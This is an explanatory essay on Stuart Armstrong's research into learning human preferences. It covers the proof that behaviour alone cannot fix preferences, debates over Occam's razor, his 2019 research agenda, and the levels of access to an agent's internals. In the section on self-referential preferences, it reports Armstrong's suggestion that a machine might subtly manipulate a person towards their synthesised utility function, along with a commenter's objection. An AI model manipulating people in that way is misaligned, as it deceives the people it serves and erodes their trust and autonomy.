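# Stuart Armstrong on black-box, white-box and structured white-box access for learning human preferences

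## 2017 to 2019: why behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

Preference learning is the attempt to work out what an agent wants from evidence about that agent. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices. A shopper who buys apples when pears are also available presumably prefers apples. Artificial intelligence researchers are interested because a machine that acts on people's behalf needs a goal, and since nobody has managed to write human goals down in full, learning them from people seems the obvious solution. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked for several years on what such learning would have to start from. In August 2020 Armstrong sorted the possible starting points into three levels of access to an agent: what it does, how its internal algorithm runs, and what the parts of that algorithm mean. The work had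 begun with the first level, and with a proof that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to determine an agent's preferences.

The standard technique for learning from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number for each situation and action, and the program searches for behaviour that earns the most reward. The inverse version starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Its advantage over plain imitation is that a machine that has learned where a driver wants to go can take a better road instead of copying the driver's mistakes.

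To infer rewards from behaviour, though, the program needs some idea of how well people pursue what they want. The usual assumption is that they act optimally, or optimally with some noise, in which case the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. People then make random mistakes, but rarely bad ones. Systematic mistakes, unlike random ones, don't average out as data accumulate. If someone sets out for the vegetarian café but goes into the donut shop every time, a program using this assumption will infer that they want donuts.

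Owain Evans and colleagues studied that case in 2015 with simulated diners in a small grid of restaurants, and their program inferred the diners' tastes and weaknesses together fairly well. In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) noted that this worked because the program had only six kinds of diner to choose among, none of them perverse. They did not mean this as a criticism, since nobody can infer preferences from behaviour without some assumptions. They asked what an observer can conclude without such a shortlist.

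### Four explanations of one dessert

A *policy* specifies the action an agent would take in every situation it could face. A *planner* turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's errors and biases as well as its competence. A *planner-reward pair* is compatible with a policy if the planner, given the reward function, produces exactly that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the complete policy. The observer can therefore predict every action and would learn nothing more by watching the person for longer.

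Take a person who, offered cake or fruit, always takes the cake. Rewards run from −1 to 1. At least four pairs fit:

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants cake and is rational | 1 | −1 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| Wants fruit and always picks the worst | −1 | 1 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
| Wants nothing and follows a fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Takes cake, whatever the rewards are |
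| Wants fruit and gives in to temptation | −1 | 1 | Takes the option with the highest reward, unless something sweet is in view |

Putting the cake in a cupboard would not show whether the person eats it out of temptation. If they then eat the fruit, temptation would explain the change, but a rational preference for cake only when it is in view would explain it equally well, because a reward function may depend on the situation. More experiments add to the policy that must be explained, and each explanation can be extended to fit the additions.

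The paper's first theorem generalises this, and its proof takes one line. For any policy and any reward function, the planner that ignores its input and always outputs that policy makes the two compatible. Behaviour therefore restricts which pairs of planner and reward function are possible, but it does not restrict the reward function on its own. Anyone who already knows that the cake-eater is rational can conclude that the cake-eater values cake at least as much as fruit, but that knowledge about the planner has to come from something other than behaviour.

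Specialists already knew of two milder ambiguities. First, adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change which behaviour is best. This is harmless because the order of preference stays the same. Second, one environment may not reveal everything an agent wants, but an observer can resolve this by watching a rational agent in more environments. Irrationality adds a third ambiguity, which observing more environments does not necessarily resolve.

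### What a wrong guess costs

*Regret* is the reward lost by following one policy instead of the best one. Suppose a helper has watched the cake-eater and must now choose the dessert. If the helper serves cake and the person wanted fruit, the person gets −1 instead of 1, a regret of 2. Serving fruit to someone who wanted cake also gives a regret of 2. A coin flip yields 0 on average whichever dessert the person wanted, so its expected regret is 1. No other policy has a lower worst-case expected regret, because a helper who serves cake with probability q has an expected regret of 2q if the person wanted fruit and 2(1 − q) if the person wanted cake, and the larger of those is never below 1.

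The worst possible regret is 2 and the best guarantee is 1, exactly half. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved that this holds in general for a learning agent whose reward signal may be faulty in unknown ways. Each world the agent might inhabit has a mirror world, in which the true rewards are reversed and the fault in the signal differs so that the agent sees the same thing in both. Because a policy loses in one world whatever it gains in the other, its regrets in the two worlds add up to the full difference between the best and worst outcomes, and at least one of them must be half of that or more. Their example is a robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reads maximum. If the robot distrusts the shower reading and bakes cakes instead, the reading for cakes may be the faulty one.

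In Armstrong and Mindermann's setup, the unknown planner corresponds to the unknown fault. Their policies are deterministic, so their helper cannot flip a coin. In the one-dessert case it therefore does even worse and risks the full 2.

The bound is a worst case over every possible reward function, including many that nobody would attribute to a human. The natural response is that an observer should start out giving less credence to far-fetched explanations, such as the one in which the person hates cake and always picks the worst option. Occam's razor is the usual way to make that precise.

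### Simplicity

Results of this kind, known as "no free lunch" theorems, generally stop applying once one assumes that the world is simple. Armstrong at first thought that this assumption might work here too, but the main claim of Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) is that it doesn't. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted their paper in 2018, and it was then retitled *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They measure an object's simplicity by its description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A simplicity prior then gives more initial credence to pairs with shorter programs.

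The cake-eater now needs a whole life, because with a single choice between two desserts everything is simple. Let the policy cover every situation this person could meet, including the evening when somebody has baked the cake with salt instead of sugar and the person, not knowing, takes a large bite. The program for such a policy is very long. Three degenerate pairs (pairs that fit perfectly and are useless as accounts of what anyone wants) can borrow it:

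- The *indifferent* planner ignores the reward function and runs the policy. Its partner is a reward of zero for everything. This is the fixed habit from the table, extended to a lifetime.
- The *greedy* planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Its partner gives 1 to whatever the policy would do in that situation and 0 to anything else. On this account the person wanted the mouthful of salt.
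- The *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its partner is the greedy pair's reward function with the sign reversed. On this account the person's every act is the thing they least wanted to do.

Each of these degenerate pairs takes only slightly more bits to describe than the policy itself. The zero reward is one instruction. The greedy planner is a loop that compares the available actions and keeps the best, and its reward function calls the policy and checks for a match. If the policy takes a hundred million bits, each degenerate pair takes a hundred million plus a small overhead, which doesn't grow with the complexity of the person. No compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy, because running its planner on its reward function yields the policy.

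The length of a description depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible pair, the one that matches human judgement about what this person wants and where they go wrong, has the code "0" and every other pair has an enormously long code. Switching languages changes description lengths by at most a constant, the length of a translator, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict themselves to "reasonable" languages, which they define narrowly. A language is c-reasonable if turning any pair into one of the three degenerate pairs, or reversing the sign of both its halves, never adds more than c bits.

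Converting the shortest compatible pair into any of the three degenerate pairs adds at most c bits, so all three lie within c bits of the minimum. Negating both the planner and the reward function also gives a pair of almost equal length that produces the same behaviour. The negative of a planner does with a reward function what the original would have done with its opposite, so the two minus signs cancel. If, in the sensible pair, our person wants fruit and is weak in the presence of sugar, the negated pair predicts every bite correctly but exactly reverses what the person wants.

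Both theorems are proved, but how much they matter depends on c being small, which the authors judge by intuition. They consider a language reasonable if its c feels low enough. I don't think this is a serious weakness, because a minus sign and a loop are short in every programming language people actually use. But it does mean that we can't use the theorems to determine which of two pairs is simpler when their complexities differ by only a few bits.

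Other measures of simplicity fare no better. A penalty on running time counts against the greedy planner, which has to call the policy once for every available action, but not against the indifferent pair. The greedy pairs also escape it if the planner can read the reward function's code, find the policy inside and run it once. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function fails because the greedy pairs have a trivial planner and the indifferent pair has a trivial reward function. Requiring the two to be of similar length excludes all three pairs, but still allows a mixture that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the rest. When Armstrong set out the argument for a wider audience in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Rohin Shah, a fellow alignment researcher, added a note that the proof is specific to description length and only suggestive about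 the techniques machine learning engineers use to keep their models simple.

### The part that is a conjecture

Nothing so far rules out that the sensible pair is itself the shortest. Occam's razor leads an observer astray only if the sensible pair is clearly longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but they do not prove it and label it a conjecture. The Future of Humanity Institute slightly overstated the result in its summary, which describes the paper as showing that a system that favours simple hypotheses will end up favouring simpler, incorrect models.

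Their first reason is the amount of detail in human error. In an experiment on anchoring, Dan Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this effect is for the person in question, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. One can use a sensible pair to calculate how far the person falls short of their own interests in each situation, whereas the same calculation gives a constant for the degenerate pairs.

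That detail might still be implicit in the policy, so the second reason, that people disagree about what counts as an error, matters more. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which many people's choices violate the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions also alters how people report their own values. If the verdict depends on who is judging and what they heard last, a particular sensible pair contains information about the judge that the policy of the person judged might not supply. This seems to me their best argument. The last one, that thinkers have looked for a simple rule for centuries without success, is weaker, as they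 concede.

The conjecture was a theorem in the version submitted to NeurIPS. NeurIPS's reviews page for *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) has three referees' reports on that version, which derived the greater length of the sensible pair from the assumption that the pattern of the person's irrationality stays complex even for someone who has the policy. The third referee called this a strong assumption without justification, and objected that the proofs contained an unspecified constant and that the results would mean little if it were large. The referee also considered the regret bound to be in substance the theorem of Everitt and colleagues. After the authors replied, the referee accepted their explanation of the assumption and raised the score, but still advised them to emphasise simplicity. The published version credits the bound to Everitt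 and colleagues and replaces the theorem with the conjecture, so these criticisms mostly concern text that the authors later changed. The first referee complained that the paper has no experiments with people and that existing methods often perform well enough in practice, which still applies to the published version.

### Kokotajlo's objection

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, writing on the discussion forum LessWrong, accepted the proofs but disputed the conjecture. Kokotajlo's first objection was that the argument proves too much: if it showed that Occam's razor fails for preferences, it would also show that it fails for physics, which few philosophers of science would accept. Physicists also explain the history of the universe by a pair, the laws of nature and the initial conditions. That pair has degenerate rivals, such as empty initial conditions with a law that this exact history then occurs,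 or initial conditions that already contain the whole history with laws that do nothing. Both rivals are barely longer than the shortest description of the history. The true laws are complicated too, and physicists have been looking for them for a long time without finishing.

Kokotajlo also challenged the argument's logic. His Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis says that the shortest way to generate a person's policy is to write down what the person wants and how they think, then run the second on the first. Every degenerate pair contains a copy of the policy. If the hypothesis is true, the shortest copy is the sensible pair, so the degenerate pairs are slightly longer. Evidence that the sensible pair is complex doesn't count against this, because the policy is complex too. Nor does the fact that the pair contains more information than the policy. Any particular way of generating something contains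 more information than the thing generated, and the shortest way still sets the thing's description length.

Armstrong agreed that the proofs had much firmer support than the conjecture, and answered on three points.

Armstrong held that the comparison with physics matches the wrong things. Physicists want to predict the world, which corresponds to finding a person's policy. Splitting that policy into wants and errors is a further step. With unlimited data and computing power, physicists would be done, but someone studying preferences would still have to decide how to split the policy. The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes a related point with a joke theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. A physicist could believe it without harm, because the predictions are the same. Two accounts of a person's preferences can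 also agree on every prediction, but a machine that maximised one would produce a very different world from a machine that maximised the other.

Kokotajlo replied that physicists care not only about prediction but also about what would have happened if, say, someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the Internet. If the law is that this exact history occurs, changing the initial conditions never changes the history, so posting the codes looks perfectly safe. This is a fair objection to the claim that physicists have no use for the split, but the analogy still fails. A physicist can often test a "what if" by arranging something similar and watching. In this set-up, the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, because the policy covers them all, and the sensible and degenerate pairs agree on all of those answers.

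Armstrong's second point was that a sensible pair yields both the policy and a complicated map of the person's biases, so its program must be at least as long as the shortest program that yields both. He compared two compressed files, one that unpacks to a picture and another that unpacks to the same picture plus a second, intricate one. The second file has to be larger if the second picture is even partly independent of the first. Kokotajlo answered that this independence is what they were disputing. If the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is true, the map of biases adds almost no length once the policy is known. Armstrong granted that this was possible, but said that somebody would have to show it, and that the failure so far to find a simple route from policy to biases is evidence against one. The exchange ended there. The inequality is sound, but its importance depends on how much length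 the biases add once the policy is known, and neither of them had a way to measure that.

The third point was the sign reversal. Kokotajlo objected that one can doubly negate any theory in any field, and nobody thinks this makes Occam's razor useless. That is true, and if the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis holds, the sensible pair would be simpler than its negated version, but only by the few bits needed for a minus sign or two. In physics such a small margin doesn't matter, because a doubly negated theory is the same theory for every practical purpose. It matters here because the machine will act on the reward function, which is reversed in the negated pair.

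Kokotajlo suspected that Occam's razor is insufficient after all, but for a different reason. A better science of the mind might describe people as having many components, none of them clearly a planner or a reward function. People would then have to argue about which components a machine should be faithful to and which it should improve on.

### Adding assumptions

Common sense might help exclude reward functions that simplicity alone does not. A commenter on Armstrong's post described going to the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich when self-injury was equally available, which seems to exclude reward functions on which the person wanted the injury. Armstrong agreed that excluding any particular reward function takes at most one bit of information, and told Kokotajlo that two bits would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But others almost as bad would remain, and excluding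 those too would more or less mean specifying the sensible pair by hand. The commenter thought that a few broad tests would exclude most of the dangerous candidates, but Armstrong wanted to see the tests written down first. Nobody in that discussion produced a set of tests that both sides accepted.

In the discussion of Kokotajlo's objection, another reader suggested listening to what people say. Someone who says "if I were more rational I'd be exercising now" seems to be directly telling us which of their actions are errors and what they want instead. Armstrong answered that speech is behaviour too, so to treat a sentence as a sincere and accurate report, the observer must already assume something about how the speaker's words relate to their wants.

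Armstrong and Mindermann call such an assumption *normative*, meaning that it concerns an agent's preferences or biases and cannot be established by observing the agent. Their example is a contestant at a spelling bee who gets a word wrong, curses, blushes and looks at the floor. A machine can learn a good deal from this about what the contestant wanted if it treats embarrassment as a sign of having failed at something one cared about, but it learns nothing about that without normative assumptions. Simplicity also becomes useful again, because supposing that most embarrassment means the same sort of thing is simpler than interpreting each blush separately. People constantly interpret one another's behaviour this way and largely agree on the results, so they must already share such assumptions. The paper's appendix contains a first attempt to use them, on a poker player whose thoughts the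 observer can inspect, and Armstrong's 2019 research agenda continued the search for preferences inside the person.

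## 2018 to 2019: looking for preferences inside the person

The appendix of the NeurIPS paper describes a poker player, Alice, who has one decision left in a hand of Texas Hold'em. She holds the kings of clubs and hearts. The cards she shares with her opponent, Bob, are the seven of hearts, the tens of clubs and spades, the queen of clubs and the king of diamonds, so she has a full house of kings and tens. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold and give up the pot, but she calls, which means matching Bob's bet and comparing cards.

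Alice may simply want the money. Or she may want Bob, and hope to flatter him by letting him win big. In this hand the second reward function is the first with its sign reversed. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that Alice acts rationally on her own estimate of who will win, and they write out two short programs that she might be running:

| Step | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob |
|---|---|---|
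| 1. Take in | Her cards, the shared cards, Bob's behaviour | The same |
| 2. Estimate her chance of winning | From the cards: 989/990 | From Bob's behaviour: say 0.2 |
| 3. Apply a rule | Call if the chance is above 0.5, otherwise fold | Call if the chance is below 0.5, otherwise fold |
| 4. Act | Call | Call |

Alice can see seven cards, which leaves 45 cards and 990 possible hands for Bob. Only one of those hands, the two remaining tens, beats hers. The 0.2 is illustrative and stands for any low estimate by someone who takes Bob's confidence at face value. One Alice calls because she expects to win and the other because she expects to lose. The call alone wouldn't show which Alice made it, but reading the program would.

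Watching Alice for longer would help too. If Bob looked nervous, the second program might put her chance of winning at 0.8 and fold, while the first would still call. The two programs are therefore different policies that agree on this hand, so the example is weaker than the theorems about complete policies. The authors concede in a footnote that we could work out what a human Alice wanted by watching her play when she knew Bob's cards, but they add that this already requires many normative assumptions. If Alice saw that Bob was losing and folded anyway, for example, she could still want money but be very bad at getting it.

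The paper states that reading the program works only if the variable names mean what they seem to mean. If the number that the second program computes from Bob's behaviour is really *Bob's* chance of winning, then 0.2 means that Alice has taken his confidence for a bluff, and she calls in order to win. Her preference has reversed, although the program's instructions are the same. A brain, unlike a program, has no variable names.

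### What a brain state stands for

This is the old problem of *symbol grounding*, or how to establish what an internal symbol or brain state refers to in the world. Armstrong proposed treating it as an empirical question. An internal variable stands for something outside if an observer who knows the variable can predict that thing. For example, an observer could work out whose chance of winning Alice's number represents by recording the number over several hundred hands and seeing who tends to win when it is high.

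The test assumes that Alice is right more often than wrong. If she reads people very badly, the number she uses as her own chance of winning may be lowest in the hands she wins. The test would then identify it as Bob's chance and get her preference backwards. This error is unlikely with a brain state that tracks whether there is a chair in the room, but it is a real danger with beliefs about which people are systematically mistaken.

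Armstrong accepted imperfect grounding. Each concept has what he called a web of connotations, meaning other concepts that vary with it in ordinary experience. A brain state that tracks being rich will also track living in a large house, and which of the two it "really" stands for hardly matters until they stop occurring together. People who want "natural" products usually take the word to imply healthy, traditional and non-polluting. Armstrong suggested that in a very unfamiliar world, where "natural" itself might no longer refer to anything, a machine should fall back on those connotations.

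There is also a risk of overfitting. A brain contains so many measurable quantities that a researcher who can combine them freely will be able to find some combination that tracked almost anything over a given month. New data would expose such a coincidence, but it would not expose a formula that takes the signals from Alice's eyes, calculates the odds and predicts the winner very well, even though Alice never worked out any odds. The knowledge would then be in the researcher's formula rather than in Alice's brain. Armstrong's answer was to choose the internal variables carefully before testing them and to distrust complicated ones.

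### From partial preferences to a utility function

In June 2019 Armstrong published Research Agenda v0.9, a plan for turning what goes on inside a person into a goal that a machine could pursue. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) presents it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the assumptions and the machine does most of the inferring. The result is a utility function for one individual at roughly one moment, which gives a single score to every possible state of the world and of the person. Armstrong knew that people do not have utility functions, but he wanted one because it tends to stay the same when a machine modifies itself and is easier to transfer between agents than other kinds of goal.

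The process begins with *partial preferences*, which compare situations that differ in one respect within the person's mental model. Examples include wishing to be rich rather than poor, and not wanting to go down an alley for fear of a mugging. Each partial preference has a weight that represents how strongly the person feels it.

At any moment people have only a few such comparisons in mind, so somebody has to ask them for more. But questions can create preferences. Armstrong therefore allowed only "one-step hypotheticals", questions that a person can answer without a long description that might sway them. "Imagine that you and your family are in space" is acceptable. Answers about extreme situations, such as heaven and hell or a world with conscious plants, get less weight because the usual connotations may not hold there.

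The machine then groups similar partial preferences and extends each group to all possible worlds, but only on that group's narrow subject. The fear of a mugging might become an aversion to pain, violence and theft everywhere, without affecting preferences about music. Finally, the machine puts the extended preferences on a common scale, multiplies them by their weights and adds them up.

Contradictions mostly turn into compromises at this stage. The earlier post *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* has the example of someone who wants both to eat bacon and to stay slim. With invented numbers, the sum might look like this:

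| Eats bacon | Bacon score | Slimness score | Total, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Total, weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| At weekends | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Never | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

With the first pair of weights, bacon at weekends wins. But people also have *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their preferences. Suppose this person would like to be less ruled by appetite. That wish changes the weights rather than entering the sum as a third column. If it changes them to the second pair, the person's utility function favours giving up bacon. To avoid loops, each meta-preference may refer only to preferences below it. A higher preference does not automatically override a lower one, so a vague desire to conform need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person.

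The machine corrects a person's factual errors but not their character flaws, so a selfish person gets a selfish utility function rather than a moral ideal. If someone wants to date a person because they mistakenly believe it will make them happy and respected, the machine keeps their wishes for happiness and respect but steers that person away from the date.

Armstrong had no solution for preferences that refer to themselves. In a very common example, most people will answer "no!" when a machine tells them what they really want, simply because a machine said it. He suggested involving the person in constructing the utility function and perhaps, once the function was known to be fairly safe, having the machine subtly manipulate the person towards it. A commenter objected that people who found this out would trust the machine less and rebel more.

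Armstrong put the chance of reaching safe AI this way at "10+%", and the chance that some of the ideas would be very useful to other methods at 95%. He saw many gaps in the implementation but no large conceptual ones, though he added that the 1950s researchers who hoped to develop AI over a summer at Dartmouth could have said the same. A later post, *Full toy model for preference learning*, applies the procedure to a simple invented agent with contradictory and underdefined preferences. After working through the example, Armstrong thought there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences.

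### A definition, and the choice behind it

The agenda avoids the 2018 result by using people's mental models, because that result concerns behaviour. Two people could act identically in every situation and still have different mental models, and those models may determine what each of them wants.

However, they settle it only for someone who already defines preferences as the comparisons people make in their mental models. Armstrong called this a normative assumption too, and wrote that "the universe does not compel us to do so". Someone else might define a person's preferences as what that person would endorse after years of reflection. A perfect brain scan would not show which definition was correct, but once people agreed on one, it could show a great deal about what Alice wants.

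The definition also conflicts with some versions of functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, not by what it is made of. If only the role of connecting inputs to outputs counts, two agents with the same policy must have the same preferences. A gigantic table listing Alice's response to every possible situation would behave exactly as she does, but it would contain no mental models, so on Armstrong's definition it would have no partial preferences. Many functionalists also count the roles that states play inside the system, and they can accept this conclusion.

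Armstrong chose mental models partly because people already rely on them to understand one another. In *Humans interpreting humans*, a post that preceded the agenda, he noted that nearly everyone agrees that a person who turns red, shouts and punches you is probably angry with you, and that a drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans. He argued that people agree because evolution gave them similar machinery for judging each other, and that they use much the same machinery on themselves. He turned this into another normative assumption, that one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about them. A reader of the post asked how an outsider without this machinery would interpret the punch, which might be a tantrum, a joke or theatre.

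Armstrong took the idea further in August 2019, after a forum user called Veedrac pointed out a gap in the argument from sign reversal. Even if simplicity cannot distinguish a planner-reward pair from its negation on paper, it might still distinguish a physical person who competently pursues good outcomes from one who pursues bad outcomes and reliably fails. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) replied that "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation that an observer adopts for some purpose, not a fact about the world.

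The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking his *intentional stance* towards something means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. This is a good way to predict a Go program, but planets are easier to predict by thinking about matter and physical laws. Armstrong's *preference stance* allows the agent to be irrational, and its purpose is to find out what would satisfy the agent rather than to predict what it will do. The 2018 paper had argued that an interpretation can be excellent for predicting an agent but useless for finding out what would satisfy it.

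In practice, people seem to predict each other better by thinking about wants and weaknesses. Armstrong attributed this to the same inherited machinery. Humans find "Thor is angry" an easy explanation of a storm because they already have a working model of anger, but written as a program from scratch, it would be much longer than the laws of electromagnetism. A machine without that model could predict people perfectly and conclude that they are fully rational, and in Armstrong's view it would not be wrong.

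This explains why the interpretation feels like a fact, but it does not fully answer Veedrac, whose point was about the physical person. The two Alices run different programs, and that difference exists whatever stance anyone takes. Armstrong's position is easier to defend as the agenda states it, where the choice lies in the definition and the rest is a matter of fact. One awkward consequence, which a commenter on the agenda pointed out, is that if preferences depend on such a choice, there are no "actual preferences" for a machine to check its answer against. Armstrong agreed, and said this was one reason he wrote of synthesising a utility function rather than learning one.

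### Objections to the agenda

Armstrong's own summary, *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, argues for building in assumptions by hand. To infer what people want, a machine needs a theory of mind, the human ability to attribute beliefs, wants and errors to others. People do this effortlessly but cannot explain how, and such abilities tend to be the hardest to program, so Armstrong concludes that someone will have to build this one in deliberately. A commenter replied that the same argument applies to recognising cats in pictures, where general learning methods had beaten anything designed specifically for cats.

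Armstrong was willing to believe that these methods would also work for theory of mind if trained on the right data, but said that preferences would still be underdefined. Both points seem right. A program learns about cats from pictures that people have labelled, and it could learn about anger and drunkenness in the same way. Using those labels would require the normative assumption that human judgements about other humans are informative. The labels would help much less in situations where people have no settled judgement.

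Another suggestion was to compute a person's preferences under several theories of mind and keep only those that every theory produced. This could make the answer more robust, but only if someone first excluded the perverse theories, because a theory and its negation produce no preferences in common.

Another commenter thought the effort might be unnecessary, because a superintelligent machine would surely know what humans want, and the hard part would be making it care. Armstrong denied that there was anything definite to know. The machine could find out what people say they want, or what they would agree to on reflection, but "what humans want" has no definition without added assumptions. This disagreement matters more than most of the others because, if the commenter is right, much of the agenda can be left to the machine.

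One reader raised a more specific objection to the step from partial preferences to all possible worlds. The reader valued positive conscious experiences but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having one. Armstrong had written in the agenda that standard machine learning should be up to the task of generalising, but the reader saw an unsolved philosophical problem. Armstrong replied that the problem belonged under symbol grounding, and agreed that standard machine learning was not up to it yet, "at all". Classifying it that way does not make it easier, because grounding by connotations works in ordinary life and the reader was asking about systems that nobody has ever encountered.

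A related worry came up in the discussion of *a theory of human values*. The philosopher William MacAskill works out what he values by doing philosophy, so a machine would apparently have to learn how to do philosophy from him to extract his meta-preferences correctly.

A critic writing in January 2020 doubted that conscious mental models were the right place to look for preferences. The critic used Sarah Constantin's picture of the mind as a game, with a "character" that has all the conscious experiences and a hidden "player" whose reasons actually drive behaviour. If a machine extracts the character's wish for cheesecake and fills the world with cheesecake, the person may feel no happier. The agenda partly addresses this by treating a preference as factually wrong when it rests on imagined satisfaction that never arrives, but that helps only when the person is mistaken about how they will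 feel. Armstrong also considered counting unconscious attitudes as partial preferences, but admitted that this is tricky when people don't endorse them, as with a fear of flying.

The most general criticism came from Charlie Steiner (2019), in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. Steiner was very sympathetic to the project but appealed to the "bitter lesson" of AI research. For years people built image recognition from features they had designed and steps they could understand, but it finally worked with much larger models, far more computing power and almost no hand-designed features. Steiner thought Armstrong's plan looked like another list of parts designed by humans. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah agreed, and added that finding a utility function that is safe to optimise is neither necessary nor sufficient for making AI safe. He preferred approaches that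 seemed more tractable, though he was glad to have the problems collected in one place. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) later challenged the choice of a utility function on other grounds, arguing that some human values may be incommensurable, so that no set of weights could put them on one scale.

The bitter lesson is a good reason to expect large models to handle the grouping and generalising better than hand-written rules. It is a weaker objection to the definition of a preference, because more computing power does not determine which of a model's accurate predictions should count as a person's wants. Steiner made much the same point against relying on prediction alone. He argued that human values appear only at a certain level of description, above biology and below population statistics, and that a machine scored on prediction will drift towards lower levels. For example,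 someone who wants to be healthy might be content to become a cyborg, but a machine that had recorded the wish as a list of working organs would prevent it.

One reader replied that no two brains store concepts in the same way either, yet a traveller who makes an honest effort can learn what people in a foreign country value. Steiner accepted the comparison, and thought that even people who agree on every everyday case can disagree widely about trolley problems or visions of utopia.

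## August 2020: three levels of access to an agent

Two years after the NeurIPS paper, people still misunderstood it. In *Learning human preferences*, posted on 18 August, Armstrong (2020) wrote that the paper's result was neither irrelevant, like many no-free-lunch theorems, nor a form of radical scepticism on which nobody can really know anything. In a comment, Steven Byrnes asked whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't unless one also had a function that took a snapshot of the brain and returned its beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong replied that a post on this issue was coming soon.

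The sequel, published later that month, is also called *Learning human preferences*, but its subtitle names three kinds of access: black-box, white-box and structured white-box. Armstrong credited Rebecca Gorman with the idea of approaching the question through system identification, the branch of engineering that builds mathematical models of a system from measurements of its inputs and outputs. An engineer might apply different voltages to a motor, record its speed each time and fit an equation accurate enough to control it. Armstrong, who said he was no expert in the field, borrowed its vocabulary and added the term "structured white-box" himself.

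### What each kind of access provides

A commenter explained the levels using a robot as an example, and Armstrong confirmed that this was what he meant. With *black-box access*, you can put the robot in any situation and see what it does, but you can't read its program. With *white-box access*, you have the source code and can run it one step at a time, but every name in it is a string of random characters. You can see that module x7 sends numbers to module m9, but not what either is for. With *structured white-box access*, you also have the right names, so you know, for example, that x7 holds the robot's beliefs. Armstrong calls these names *tags*.

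Access is what an observer can do with the agent, and knowledge is what the observer learns from that access. In principle, complete access at one level gives complete knowledge of that level. In practice, a robot with only a hundred on-off sensors has 2<sup>100</sup> possible readings at any moment, and an observer running a billion tests a second would need about 40 trillion years to try each one once. Armstrong sets that difficulty aside and asks whether someone with complete access at one level can work out the level above, and whether someone with partial access can fill in the rest.

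Partial and mixed access are common. An observer might have half the code, or tags for a few modules, and engineers seem to use *grey-box* for anything between black-box and white-box. People appear to have a mixture of black-box and structured white-box access to one another. When someone freezes on stage, we conclude that they are probably terrified, without knowing anything about the neurons involved. Calling this "access" overstates it, because we only guess using a theory of mind, whereas the tags in structured white-box access are correct by definition.

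### From behaviour to algorithm

Many algorithms can produce the same behaviour. One program adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both print 5,050, so nobody could tell from the output which one was running. Armstrong's examples include angels that imitate general relativity and models with extra machinery that does nothing. He also mentions matrix mechanics and wave mechanics, two versions of quantum mechanics that looked very different until physicists showed they were equivalent.

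Engineers choose among such models by purpose. A straight-line fit is fine for a lot of rough work, but it would be stupid to calibrate a sensitive particle detector that way when much better models are available. Engineers may also choose a class of models in advance and fit the details to the data, which they call a grey-box approach too. Many people in Armstrong's circle, and some philosophers, would pick the simplest algorithm. Armstrong thinks simplicity works very well at this stage but fails with preferences.

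Applying Occam's razor to behaviour alone is effective for predicting or controlling an agent, since any algorithm that gets all the behaviour right is good enough. It is less suited to Armstrong's own project, because in his 2019 agenda he looks for preferences in people's mental models, and the shortest program that reproduces someone's behaviour need not contain those models. Finding preferences in that sense requires looking inside the person's head.

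### From algorithm to tags

Suppose the observer looks inside the robot and finds three modules. Two of them, x7 and k2, receive information from the sensors and send their results to m9, which drives the wheels. The observer has three tags to assign: "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

Three tags can be assigned to three modules in six ways. If a tag is only a label, any of the six will do, and so will any other word, such as "Tuna", which Armstrong uses as a tag in one of his diagrams.

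Now assume that beliefs and preferences both feed into the action selector. Only m9 receives anything from the other two modules, so it must be the action selector. Either x7 is beliefs and k2 is preferences, or the other way round. Swapping the two labels doesn't make the description any longer, so simplicity can't be used to choose between them.

Armstrong next assumes that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs, so observations should affect the preference module less. If the numbers in x7 change several times a second and those in k2 last changed in March, then k2 holds the preferences, which leaves only one of the six taggings.

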